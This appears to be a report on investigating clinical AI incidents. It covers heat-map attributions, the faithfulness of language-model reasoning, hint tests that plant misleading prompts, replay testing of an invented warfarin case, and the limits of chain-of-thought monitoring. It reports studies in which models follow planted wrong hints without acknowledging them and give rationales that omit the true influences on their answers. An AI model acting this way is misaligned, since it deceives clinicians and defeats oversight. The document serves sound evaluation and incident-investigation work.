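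The best argument for attributions is that they have exposed real faults. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray in which the AI wrongly reported a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. All four heat-map methods highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. The network had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, so it could miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Wienholt and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks used the "L" and "R" markers on X-rays to detect pneumonia and COVID-19.

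Feature scores can provide similar leads. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* describes a high-risk heart patient whom a model rated low risk. LIME indicated that the model had given too much weight to a normal heart tracing and too little to a raised blood marker of heart failure.

Feature scores can also reveal a wrong input, because software often prints each value beside its score. Suppose the hospital in the warfarin case had entered the same INR of 1.6 into a conventional dose calculator. A feature list might have put "INR 1.6" at the top, and anyone who checked the laboratory record would have seen that the recorded value was 2.7. But even if the list accurately showed how the calculator used its inputs, it could still have led a hurried doctor to the wrong dose.

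A missing value can be hard to spot from feature scores. If a risk model replaces a missing lactate result with the average, and the baseline for the feature scores is also the average, lactate gets a feature score of zero. It then looks irrelevant, although its absence may be why the estimated risk was too low. Investigators need to compare the list of feature scores with the recorded input and look for expected tests that are missing.

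### The weight an attribution deserves

An incident report should present an attribution as a lead. The lead deserves more weight when the method has passed a randomisation test on the same model, when the result is stable across runs and reasonable baselines, and when the map comes from the model's own calculation, as in MedicalPatchNet. A heat map that highlights something clinically irrelevant is usually worth following up. But markers and tubes have sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges would highlight them whether or not the model used them.

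For any heat map or feature score, the report should give the method, its settings, the baseline and the model version, so that others can repeat the calculation. The report can include the observation that Grad-CAM highlighted the chest tube, but claiming that the tube caused the collapsed-lung finding requires a rerun in which the output changes once the tube is removed from the image. If the model version no longer exists, the report can list the tube as a possible cause and state that nobody could test it. Investigators likewise shouldn't clear the software because a heat map is centred on the correct part of the lung.

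## Whether a model's written reasons can be believed

Unlike the models behind most heat maps, a language-model assistant writes its own reasons. They read much like a doctor's, so investigators may be inclined to treat them as a witness statement. An assistant can produce up to three texts that look like explanations, and investigators need to know which one they have.

### Three texts that look alike

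A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far and adding it to that text. It writes all three texts this way, but starts from different material each time.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer. That text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer, and it often improves performance on hard problems. But the model still has the original prompt, so a line in the patient's notes can influence a dose without appearing in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment by Boppana and colleagues, who measured models' internal activity and found that models often settled on an answer early, then went on writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

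The rationale is the text that the clinician sees. The model may write it before or after the recommendation, depending on the developer's instructions. A rationale written afterwards can't have influenced the recommendation.

The third text is the model's reply when an investigator asks, "Why did you say that?" The model has no memory of how it reached its answer, so it predicts a reply that fits the earlier conversation. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often wrongly predicted how changing a prompt would affect their own output. The paper recommends treating such self-reports only as supplementary evidence.

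Some providers show only a summary of the chain of thought, partly to stop competitors from training models on the full text and partly to keep unsuitable text from users. The summary may omit an influence that appears in the full text, so investigators should ask the provider for the original.

The rationale can also omit things that appear in the chain of thought. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

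| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

Hint-related words appeared only in the chain of thought in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint in 819 cases, and none of its visible answers contained a hint-related word.

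These figures are approximate because a keyword search misses paraphrases and can count words such as "source" or "evaluation" when they have nothing to do with the hint. Such false matches are more likely in a long chain of thought than in a short answer. The gap is still large enough that an investigator should ask for the chain of thought before drawing conclusions from the rationale. In the warfarin case, the text on the doctor's screen was the rationale. If the assistant also wrote a chain of thought, the developer or model provider may still have it.

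### Two ways to test a stated reason

Researchers can remove a fact the model gave as a reason and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the fact may have mattered. They can also add a hint and check whether the answer moves towards it and whether the explanation mentions it.

Hint tests go back at least to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. As Young recounts, they showed that features of a prompt could bias a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on models built to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When the models used a hint, they disclosed it as little as 25% of the time.

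Four measures summarise the results of these tests. Suppose a model answers N questions and gives Tᵢ reasons for question i. Let aᵢ be its original answer, aᵢₜ its answer after reason t is removed, and cᵢ the correct answer. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

**Causal density** is the average share of removals that change the answer:

Causal density = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [aᵢₜ ≠ aᵢ]

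**Damage rate** covers only the N⁺ questions that the model first answered correctly. It is the average share of removals that make the answer wrong:

Damage rate = (1/N⁺) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [aᵢₜ ≠ cᵢ]

**Rescue rate** covers the N⁻ questions that the model first answered wrongly. It is the average share of removals that make the answer right:

Rescue rate = (1/N⁻) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [aᵢₜ = cᵢ]

**Acknowledgement rate** belongs to the hint test:

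Acknowledgement rate = explanations that mention the hint ÷ all explanations given with a hint present

For example, if a model gives four reasons for a diagnosis and its answer changes after one of the four removals, that question contributes 25% to the causal density.

### Removing a stated reason

Much of the direct evidence on medical questions comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question, and then its answer. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

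| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Removing a reason changed the answer only about one time in ten, and was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely, though not definitive, evidence that the models had often reached their answers some other way and then justified them.

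The rescue rates are less damning than they look, because the models gave few wrong answers. GPT-5 got eight questions wrong and 92 right. A 31% rescue rate on eight questions is a gain of about 2.5 correct answers, while a 5% damage rate on 92 questions is a loss of about 4.6. Removals therefore reduced GPT-5's total number of correct answers, and the same is true of the other two models. We would expect this if at least some of the cited facts mattered.

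Low causal density doesn't prove that the reasons were unfaithful either. One question describes a baby boy with silver hair, light skin and repeated infections, which together suggest a rare immune disorder. One of the cited reasons was his "recurrent bacterial infections". With those words blanked out, the next sentence still described his hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a model that had relied on the infections could still give the same answer. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the general point that this kind of test can't distinguish an unnecessary reason from one that the remaining text repeats.

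Similarly, a doctor who recognises a disease from three classic signs would often make the same diagnosis with one sign hidden, but that wouldn't make their account of the three signs false.

A second study, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026), tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two medical models, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them one by one. Overall, 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, with 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. By this measure, the reasons given for correct answers were less faithful. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible medical reasons.

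Question difficulty could be a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. Easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one changes little, and models usually get these questions right. Bolla and colleagues did find that removing clues changed fewer answers on easy questions.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. When the researchers asked each question ten times without removing anything, MedGemma's answers agreed 96% of the time on average and OpenBioLLM's 73%. A model is more likely to be inconsistent when its answer is wrong, so a wrong answer may change on a second attempt whatever the researchers remove. Bolla and colleagues don't describe subtracting these chance changes from the removal results. They found that removals changed fewer answers when a model answered more consistently, which is the pattern chance variation would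 produce.

Their worked example counts DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism among the concepts that drove an answer, but the model inferred both, and neither is a finding in the printed case. It is therefore unclear what the researchers removed from the question to test the influence of these concepts.

The study gives investigators reason not to assume that a correct recommendation has a faithful rationale, though it doesn't establish that correct answers come with worse explanations. A second model's agreement is also weak support for the first model's reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts they cited overlapped. The true overlap may be higher, because the measure may treat different wordings as different concepts. Even the concepts a single model cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one run to the next.

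### Planting a hint

Hint tests are easier to interpret because the researchers know what they added. Afolabi and colleagues took the same 100 exam questions and added a line pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
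| Answers that matched the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Acknowledgement rate | 0% | 51% | 0% |

All three models usually followed the wrong hint, and only Claude's explanations ever mentioned it. Claude followed the hint in about 80% of cases whether or not its explanation mentioned it. Its explanations mentioned 41 of the 80 wrong hints it followed.

When the hint was correct, it changed between 9 and 14 of each model's answers, but none of the explanations mentioned it. An investigator who saw only those explanations would have found sound medical reasons for a correct answer and no sign that a hint had changed it.

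The experiment also tested whether the position of the correct answer could sway the models. The researchers showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then a question whose correct answer was a different option. The models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. Turpin and colleagues had found that position could sway earlier models. The newer models may be more robust, or the exam questions may have been too easy for position to matter.

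We can draw only limited conclusions about hospitals from this experiment. An explicit hint from the user is close to an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions, so a stray line in a patient's notes may have less influence. The models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers. The researchers used text patterns to find mentions of the hint, and these could miss a subtle one. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 74% runs from 65% to 82%. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced all three.

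*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical benchmark of this kind. It contains 1,804 questions, each with a plain version and 14 hinted ones. There are seven types of hint, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and the model's own earlier answer. Each type is used twice per question, with a different target answer each time. Seven models gave more than 189,000 responses.

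The benchmark measures three things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers without a hint.
- **Sycophancy** is the share of hinted questions on which the model switches to the suggested answer.
- **Faithfulness** concerns those switches, and measures whether the chain of thought mentions the hint behind them.

The printed formula for faithfulness divides by all hinted questions, so a model can't score higher than its switching rate. The published scores therefore make more sense as a share of only the questions where the model switched its answer.

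GPT-4o was the most accurate model, at 82.8%, but it scored only 20% to 30% on faithfulness. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, scored 84% on faithfulness and 78.2% on accuracy. Ji and colleagues left OpenAI's o4-mini-high out of the faithfulness comparison because it often gave no explicit reasoning.

Hints presented as clinical guidelines disrupted the models' reasoning least. When the hint was their own earlier answer, the models rarely switched, but average faithfulness fell below 10%. Like the copied line in the warfarin case, that hint presents a decision as already made. A copied plan could therefore influence a recommendation without appearing in the reasoning, though the benchmark didn't test real patient notes.

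An investigator can't apply a faithfulness score from one of these studies to another assistant, because the models and the methods of measurement differ too much. Young reports that changing the method used to detect hints in a chain of thought can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

### When the model needs its reasoning

Models can answer many of these questions without writing any reasoning first. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the poor results. In their view, a chain of thought may only rationalise an answer the model could reach without it, but is much more informative when the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. In their own experiments, a monitor reading the text could almost always detect what it was looking for. Baker and colleagues also found in 2025 that reading the chain of thought was a reliable way to catch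 models cheating on programming tasks.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on medical diagnosis, among other tasks. In one experiment, a model chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 items of information, such as the patient's age, sex and laboratory values. For the main test, the researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain of thought.

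They then deleted one item and compared many answers with and without it. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the item and p₀ the share without it, the minimum share of correct answers that the item influenced is:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, R is 20%, which means that at least a fifth of the correct answers depended on the patient's sex.

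In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never openly used either. The main results come from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the largest of the four models tested had 31 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for the largest commercial models.

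The researchers also checked whether these items affected the answer separately from the reasoning. They took chains of thought written without an item and inserted the item just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the written reasoning, even though it wasn't named there. Knowing the patient's sex may have made the model consider some diagnoses sooner than others.

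*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. If a model needs its chain of thought to answer, the text must contain some information about the answer, but not necessarily the information an investigator is looking for.

The defence still holds in a narrower form. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become reliable when the model needs many consecutive steps to work out the thing the investigator wants to know about, and they think this was probably true of the experiments by Emmons and colleagues. Calculating a dose from weight, kidney function and several earlier results might take that many steps, but copying 5 mg from an old note wouldn't, because the model has nothing to work out. In the warfarin case, a chain of thought that didn't mention the copied line would therefore be poor evidence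 that the line had no effect.

Evidence from older models may not apply to newer ones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

### Treating the rationale as a hypothesis

All these experiments measure how often something happens across many answers. Bürger and colleagues point out that their method can't determine whether an item influenced any single answer. An investigator with one injured patient needs to know what happened in that patient's case, and even a well-measured rate for the same model wouldn't show that.

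The written reasons are still useful. A chain of thought that openly uses a suspicious input is a strong lead. If the warfarin assistant had written that it was choosing 5 mg because of the plan in the notes, the copied line would be the first thing to check. A mention alone is a weaker lead, because models often repeat all of a patient's details at the start of their reasoning and never use some again. The investigator also can't rule out an input just because the text doesn't mention it.

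The rationale is also good evidence of what the doctor read, so it can help explain why they accepted the dose even if it is a poor guide to why the assistant recommended it. An incident report can state that the assistant gave an INR of 1.6 as its reason for recommending 5 mg, but the investigator would need further evidence to state that this was the real reason.

An explanation can also be partly faithful. In their review of evaluation methods, Jiang and colleagues favour treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. For example, the low INR may have led the assistant to raise the dose, and the copied line may have supplied the figure of 5 mg. The rationale would then accurately explain the increase but leave out where the amount came from.

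Bolla and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a hypothesis about a model's reasoning, which is the right approach for an investigation. If the INR of 1.6 led to the warfarin recommendation, the assistant should stop recommending 5 mg when given the correct value of 2.7 with everything else unchanged. If it still recommends 5 mg, the rationale left out something important, and the copied line becomes the most likely cause.

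## Testing an explanation by running the case again

If investigators have the recorded input and can still run the same model version, they can directly test a stated reason for the model's advice. A replay runs the model again on the original input, and a counterfactual test changes one element of that input. Investigators have to run each test many times, because a language model can give different advice on the same input.

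### Why the same input can give different outputs

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one, so the answers should be identical.

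In practice, running the same case again often produces a different answer, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

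These differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The answer about one patient can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

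Hardware can also change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that answers at temperature 0 changed with the type and number of processors. Answers varied more in models that reason at length. Calculating with more digits removed nearly all of the variation.

Developers can also make the software add numbers in the same order every time. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Detent* (2026) reports a method that adds only 4% to 17% to the time per token. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software must also schedule requests and reuse stored calculations consistently. If this mode was off when the doctor used the assistant, turning it on later gives investigators a repeatable answer, but it may not be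 the one the doctor saw.

Clinical software can vary between runs in ways that matter to patients. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical input. At temperature 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 of the tasks. In 28 of those, it changed a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose from one run to another. It passed fewer than a fifth of its runs, so the study mostly shows a weak model failing in different ways, and better models may vary less.

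Average scores can hide this kind of instability, because an average over many questions can stay about the same while the answer about one patient changes. On the clinical benchmark *LiveClin* (2026), the scores of reasoning models varied by no more than 0.45 percentage points over three runs. Such a figure doesn't show whether individual answers changed, though a developer could quote it as evidence of consistency.

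A single replay that doesn't reproduce the harmful advice proves little. If an assistant gives harmful advice in 90% of runs, one replay in ten will look harmless on average. Even 20 harmless replays in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and it takes about 380 to bring that limit down to 1%. A single replay that does reproduce the advice is also weak evidence, because it shows that the assistant can give the advice but not that it usually does.

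When many replays all fail to produce the recorded advice, investigators should first suspect that the replay differs from the original run. The developer may have supplied a later version of the system, or the input may lack an instruction that the original contained.

### The procedure

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure much like this one. An automated system finds odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to look for the causes. In one example, a Gemma model misdescribed the results of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the names had caused most of the errors.

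That work wasn't clinical, but an investigator can use much the same steps:

1. **Freeze the system.** Use the model version, system prompt, retrieved documents and sampling settings logged for the case. Lowering the temperature to get tidier results would test a different system. Bellibatlu and colleagues' larger model placed orders in 21 tasks at a temperature near 0, compared with 43 at 0.7.
2. **Check the replay.** Rerun some other logged requests from the same period and see whether the advice broadly matches the logged answers.
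3. **List the rival explanations.** Ask the developer, the treating team and a pharmacist for theirs before running any edits.
4. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Write down the edits, the number of runs, the comparison that matters most and one question for scoring every answer, such as "Does the assistant recommend 5 mg a day?" Decide how to score borderline answers such as "4 to 5 mg".
5. **Replay the original input many times.** Use at least 20 fresh runs. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, would only repeat one draw.
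6. **Change one element at a time.** Include a placebo, such as deleting an irrelevant line, to see how much the advice changes when nothing important has.
7. **Change the elements together.** This can reveal causes that the single changes miss.
8. **Score the answers blind.** The scorer shouldn't know which version of the input produced an answer.
9. **Report every run.** Give a rate and an interval for each version, including the ones that changed nothing.

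Repeated runs should be scored on the advice they give, not their wording. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that one model worded its answer uniquely in up to 99% of runs, although the meaning stayed close. Automated measures of similarity in meaning aren't enough either, because two answers can be almost identical except for the dose.

The result may also depend on how the investigator words an edit. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measures this variation separately by asking each question in five wordings, 30 times each. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent redo each edit from a short description, and about 90% of the results held up. An investigator could ask a second person to make the main edit independently.

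Some assistants take many steps, such as searching the record, opening results and drafting an order. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a replay method for such systems, tested in a simulated online shop. The method restores everything to its state just before one step, replaces that step and lets the assistant continue. A placebo run repeats the original step instead, because a second attempt may succeed without any change. The placebo proved necessary, since 16 of 78 failures that had already recurred on fresh attempts turned into successes in at least two of five placebo runs.

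Running the tests is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues paid $1 to $2 per investigation for the AI model that designed and judged the experiments, plus the cost of running the model under test. A hospital would pay far more for staff time and for access to the right version of the model under test.

### How to calculate the interval

A rate from 20 runs is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate and works well with small numbers. If k of n runs give the advice and p = k/n, the 95% interval is

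[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 4 of 20 runs, p is 0.20 and the interval is 8% to 42%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 1 of 20 runs, it gives a range of −5% to 15%, but a rate can't be negative.

### The warfarin case replayed

In the invented warfarin case, the two main suspected causes were the stale INR of 1.6 and the copied line about 5 mg. The investigators ran four versions of the input 20 times each and counted the runs that recommended 5 mg. These results are also invented.

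| Input | Runs recommending 5 mg | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| INR corrected to 2.7 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Copied line removed | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| Both changed | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

The low INR was the stated reason for the advice but not its main cause. With the correct INR of 2.7, which gave no reason to raise the dose, the assistant still recommended 5 mg in 17 runs. Removing the copied line reduced the number of runs recommending 5 mg from 18 to 4, a fall of 70 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 84, calculated from the Wilson limits). Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

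Repairing the interface alone would therefore probably not have prevented the advice. With the correct INR, 15% of runs avoided the 5 mg dose, so the repair would have changed the advice in at most about 15 of every 100 such requests. The original input led to the 5 mg dose in 90 of every 100. On these figures, the chance that a working interface would have changed the advice this doctor saw is at most 15 in 90, or about one in six. The true chance could be higher because 20 runs is a small sample. If the true rate of 5 mg advice with the correct INR were 64%, the bottom of its interval, the chance could be as high as 40%.

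The stale INR may still have had some effect. With the line removed, the assistant recommended 5 mg in four runs with an INR of 1.6 and in one run with 2.7. A gap of three runs could easily be chance. Even the small difference between 18 and 17 could be real, but reliably detecting a true difference between 90% and 85% would take nearly 700 runs of each version. The hospital should repair the interface in any case, since a missing result could mislead both the assistant and the doctor about other patients.

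The scoring question also misses smaller increases. After the investigators removed the line, the assistant may have recommended a smaller increase, such as 3.5 mg, in many of the remaining 16 runs. The low INR could then be a genuine reason for raising the dose a little, even though it wasn't the reason for 5 mg. A second scoring question, "Does the assistant recommend any increase?", would have settled this if the investigators had included it in their plan.

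They could also change the copied line to "plan: increase warfarin to 4 mg". If most of the recommendations then changed to 4 mg, that would be strong evidence that the assistant had taken the figure from the note. If the medication list included clarithromycin, they could delete that entry and run the case again. Unchanged advice would suggest that the assistant had ignored the drug's interaction with warfarin.

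### How the test can mislead

Testing possible causes one at a time can mislead investigators when more than one contributed. If either the stale INR or the copied line had been enough to produce the 5 mg dose, correcting one would have changed nothing because the other remained, and an investigator would have wrongly ruled out both. If it had taken both to produce the dose, correcting either would have stopped the advice, and each might have looked like the only cause. Testing the elements in combination distinguishes these cases, but each additional element doubles the number of combinations. Five elements produce 32 versions, or 640 runs if each version is run 20 times, so investigators usually have to choose the most plausible combinations.

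An edit can also produce an impossible patient record. If the investigator enters an INR of 2.7 but leaves a note describing the INR as too low, the model may respond to the contradiction. Deleting a whole note to remove one line also removes everything else in the note. An edit meant to test whether a repair would have helped should match what a working interface would have sent, including any older results. A pharmacist who reads the edited records without knowing their purpose could spot impossible combinations.

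A change that prevents the advice doesn't necessarily reveal the root cause. Canale and Soulis make this point about their own method, in which any effective correction counts even if the trouble began earlier. Removing the copied line stopped most of the 5 mg recommendations, but the test can't show why staff kept copying an old plan or why the developer let the assistant treat it as current.

The people running the tests may want a particular result. A developer might prefer to blame the hospital's notes, and the hospital might prefer to blame the model. Either could stop testing as soon as the results looked favourable, or try several edits and report only one. Ideally, an independent laboratory runs the agreed plan. If only the developer can run the model, the other parties should watch, receive every raw answer and add some test inputs of their own.

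Some developers may refuse all access. They have less reason to refuse a replay than a request for the model itself, since a replay only requires someone to send inputs to the right version and return the answers. The hospital may be able to enter the edited records through its own test account instead, but it would have to rely on the developer to say which version is running and might not see the system prompt. If nobody can run the test, the report should record the refusal and list the explanation for the decision as untested.

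### Using a substitute model

After the provider retires a model, investigators can only rerun the case on a similar one, and even a close substitute can behave differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the same small Qwen model at two levels of numerical precision. The ten tasks in which its orders varied at low precision also produced varying orders at the higher precision, but the kind of failure changed. At low precision, the model sent orders to the wrong place in eight of the ten tasks and left them out on some runs of four. At the higher precision, it never sent them to the wrong place but left them out on some runs of all ten.

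A change in the prompt can have opposite effects on two sizes of the same model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave models 60 descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each needed care. Letting the model answer freely instead of choosing a letter raised the accuracy of a small Gemma model by 16.7 percentage points but lowered that of a larger Gemma model by 10. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) found that three models from different companies, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced markedly different patterns of output for the same clinical scenarios, even at a temperature of 0.

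A test on a substitute model can show that a copied plan could change a model's dose advice. That makes the explanation more credible and may be enough reason for a hospital to clean up its notes. But it can't establish that the copied plan changed the retired model's advice, and the report shouldn't present rates from the substitute as estimates for the original. If the copied plan doesn't change the substitute's advice, that is weak evidence that it didn't change the original's.

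If the hospital kept old requests with their answers, investigators can check how closely the substitute matches the original model by running a few hundred of these requests through it and comparing its advice with the logged advice, especially for warfarin. Results from a substitute that gives the same dose in almost every case and also repeats the harmful recommendation deserve more weight than results from one chosen because it comes from the same company. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid needing a substitute in future cases by keeping a copy of each version.

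### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a fact from those numbers, such as whether a patient is in danger. In principle, a probe might show that the warfarin assistant's internal activity encoded the interaction with clarithromycin, but this wouldn't show that the assistant had used the information.

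Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a large gap between the hazards detectable in a model's internal activity and those its answers identified. They gave an open model 400 messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard. A probe of the model's internal activity separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the model's answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards. The researchers then altered that activity to try to correct the answers. Their best method fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

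The probe's score may overstate how well the model represented the danger. A single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe could classify many cases correctly just by recognising that doctor's writing. Even if the score is accurate, it shows only that the model contained information about the danger, and an investigator needs to know what determined the answer.

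Fraile Navarro and colleagues addressed that question more directly by keeping the clinical text fixed and changing only the form of the answer. The internal patterns they linked to medicine were active while the models read about the patient but inactive when the models chose an answer letter. The strongest signs of the format's effect were therefore near the final choice. The researchers don't rule out earlier differences that their measurements missed.

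Researchers use feature tracing to try to follow the whole path from prompt to answer. They break a model's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and draw a graph of how these influence one another. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a medical example from Anthropic's 2025 research. Given a description of a pregnant patient, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a question about visual disturbances. These are a symptom of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition linked to high blood pressure. The graph included a feature for preeclampsia, although the prompt hadn't named it. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model produced a question about loss of appetite instead, which fitted its alternative diagnosis.

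That experiment is good evidence that the feature mattered, because the answer changed when the researchers changed the feature. The graph alone is weaker evidence. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that the method builds the graph from a simplified replacement for parts of the model, so the graph only approximates the original. Each graph also explains the choice of only one token. A warfarin recommendation with its rationale contains many tokens, so the investigator would have to decide which ones to trace.

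Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help explain its ordinary behaviour. They asked an AI model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's answer. The predicting model did no better with any of three such tools than with the transcript alone. One of the tools describes internal activity in words, and its descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the answer. Members of the team had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result. The study didn't test feature tracing, and it used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

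The team also looked for evidence that a model has special knowledge of its own workings. They trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and used the same data to train each model to predict changes in the other's answers. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Asking the warfarin assistant to predict the result of a replay would therefore not be a substitute for running one.

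Looking inside the model can't yet settle a clinical case, and it requires more access than a replay because investigators need the model's internal numbers as well as its answers. When both methods are available, a replay takes less work and tests the explanation more directly. Internal methods would be most useful when investigators can't test the explanation with a clean edit to the case, for example if they suspected that the assistant had behaved differently because it took the request for a test. Even then, they should report a feature or graph only as a lead, unless researchers changed that part of the same model and the advice changed with it.

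## Deciding whether the output caused the harm

In the invented warfarin case, the replays traced the 5 mg recommendation mainly to a copied line in the notes, but they don't show that the recommendation injured the patient. The recommendation caused the injury only if it changed the doctor's decision and the new dose then caused the bleeding.

Investigators need to judge these two links separately, because either can be missing. If the doctor had already settled on 5 mg, the advice was wrong but didn't change the dose. If the infection and the clarithromycin would have made the woman bleed on 3 mg, the advice changed her dose but not what happened to her. A correct output can also contribute to an injury. For example, an image reader may correctly mark a small lump in the lung that would never have caused trouble, and the lung may then collapse during the biopsy.

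### What drug safety offers

Illness after taking a medicine often has other possible causes, so drug-safety reviewers have long had to judge how likely it is that the drug caused the illness in each case. One of their most common tools is the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions. Total scores range from −4 to +13, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions in an Intensive Care Unit*. A score of 9 or more classes the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful. An answer of "don't know" scores 0.

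| Naranjo question | Yes | No | Use for an AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports conclusively link the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Limited, because the software may have changed since |
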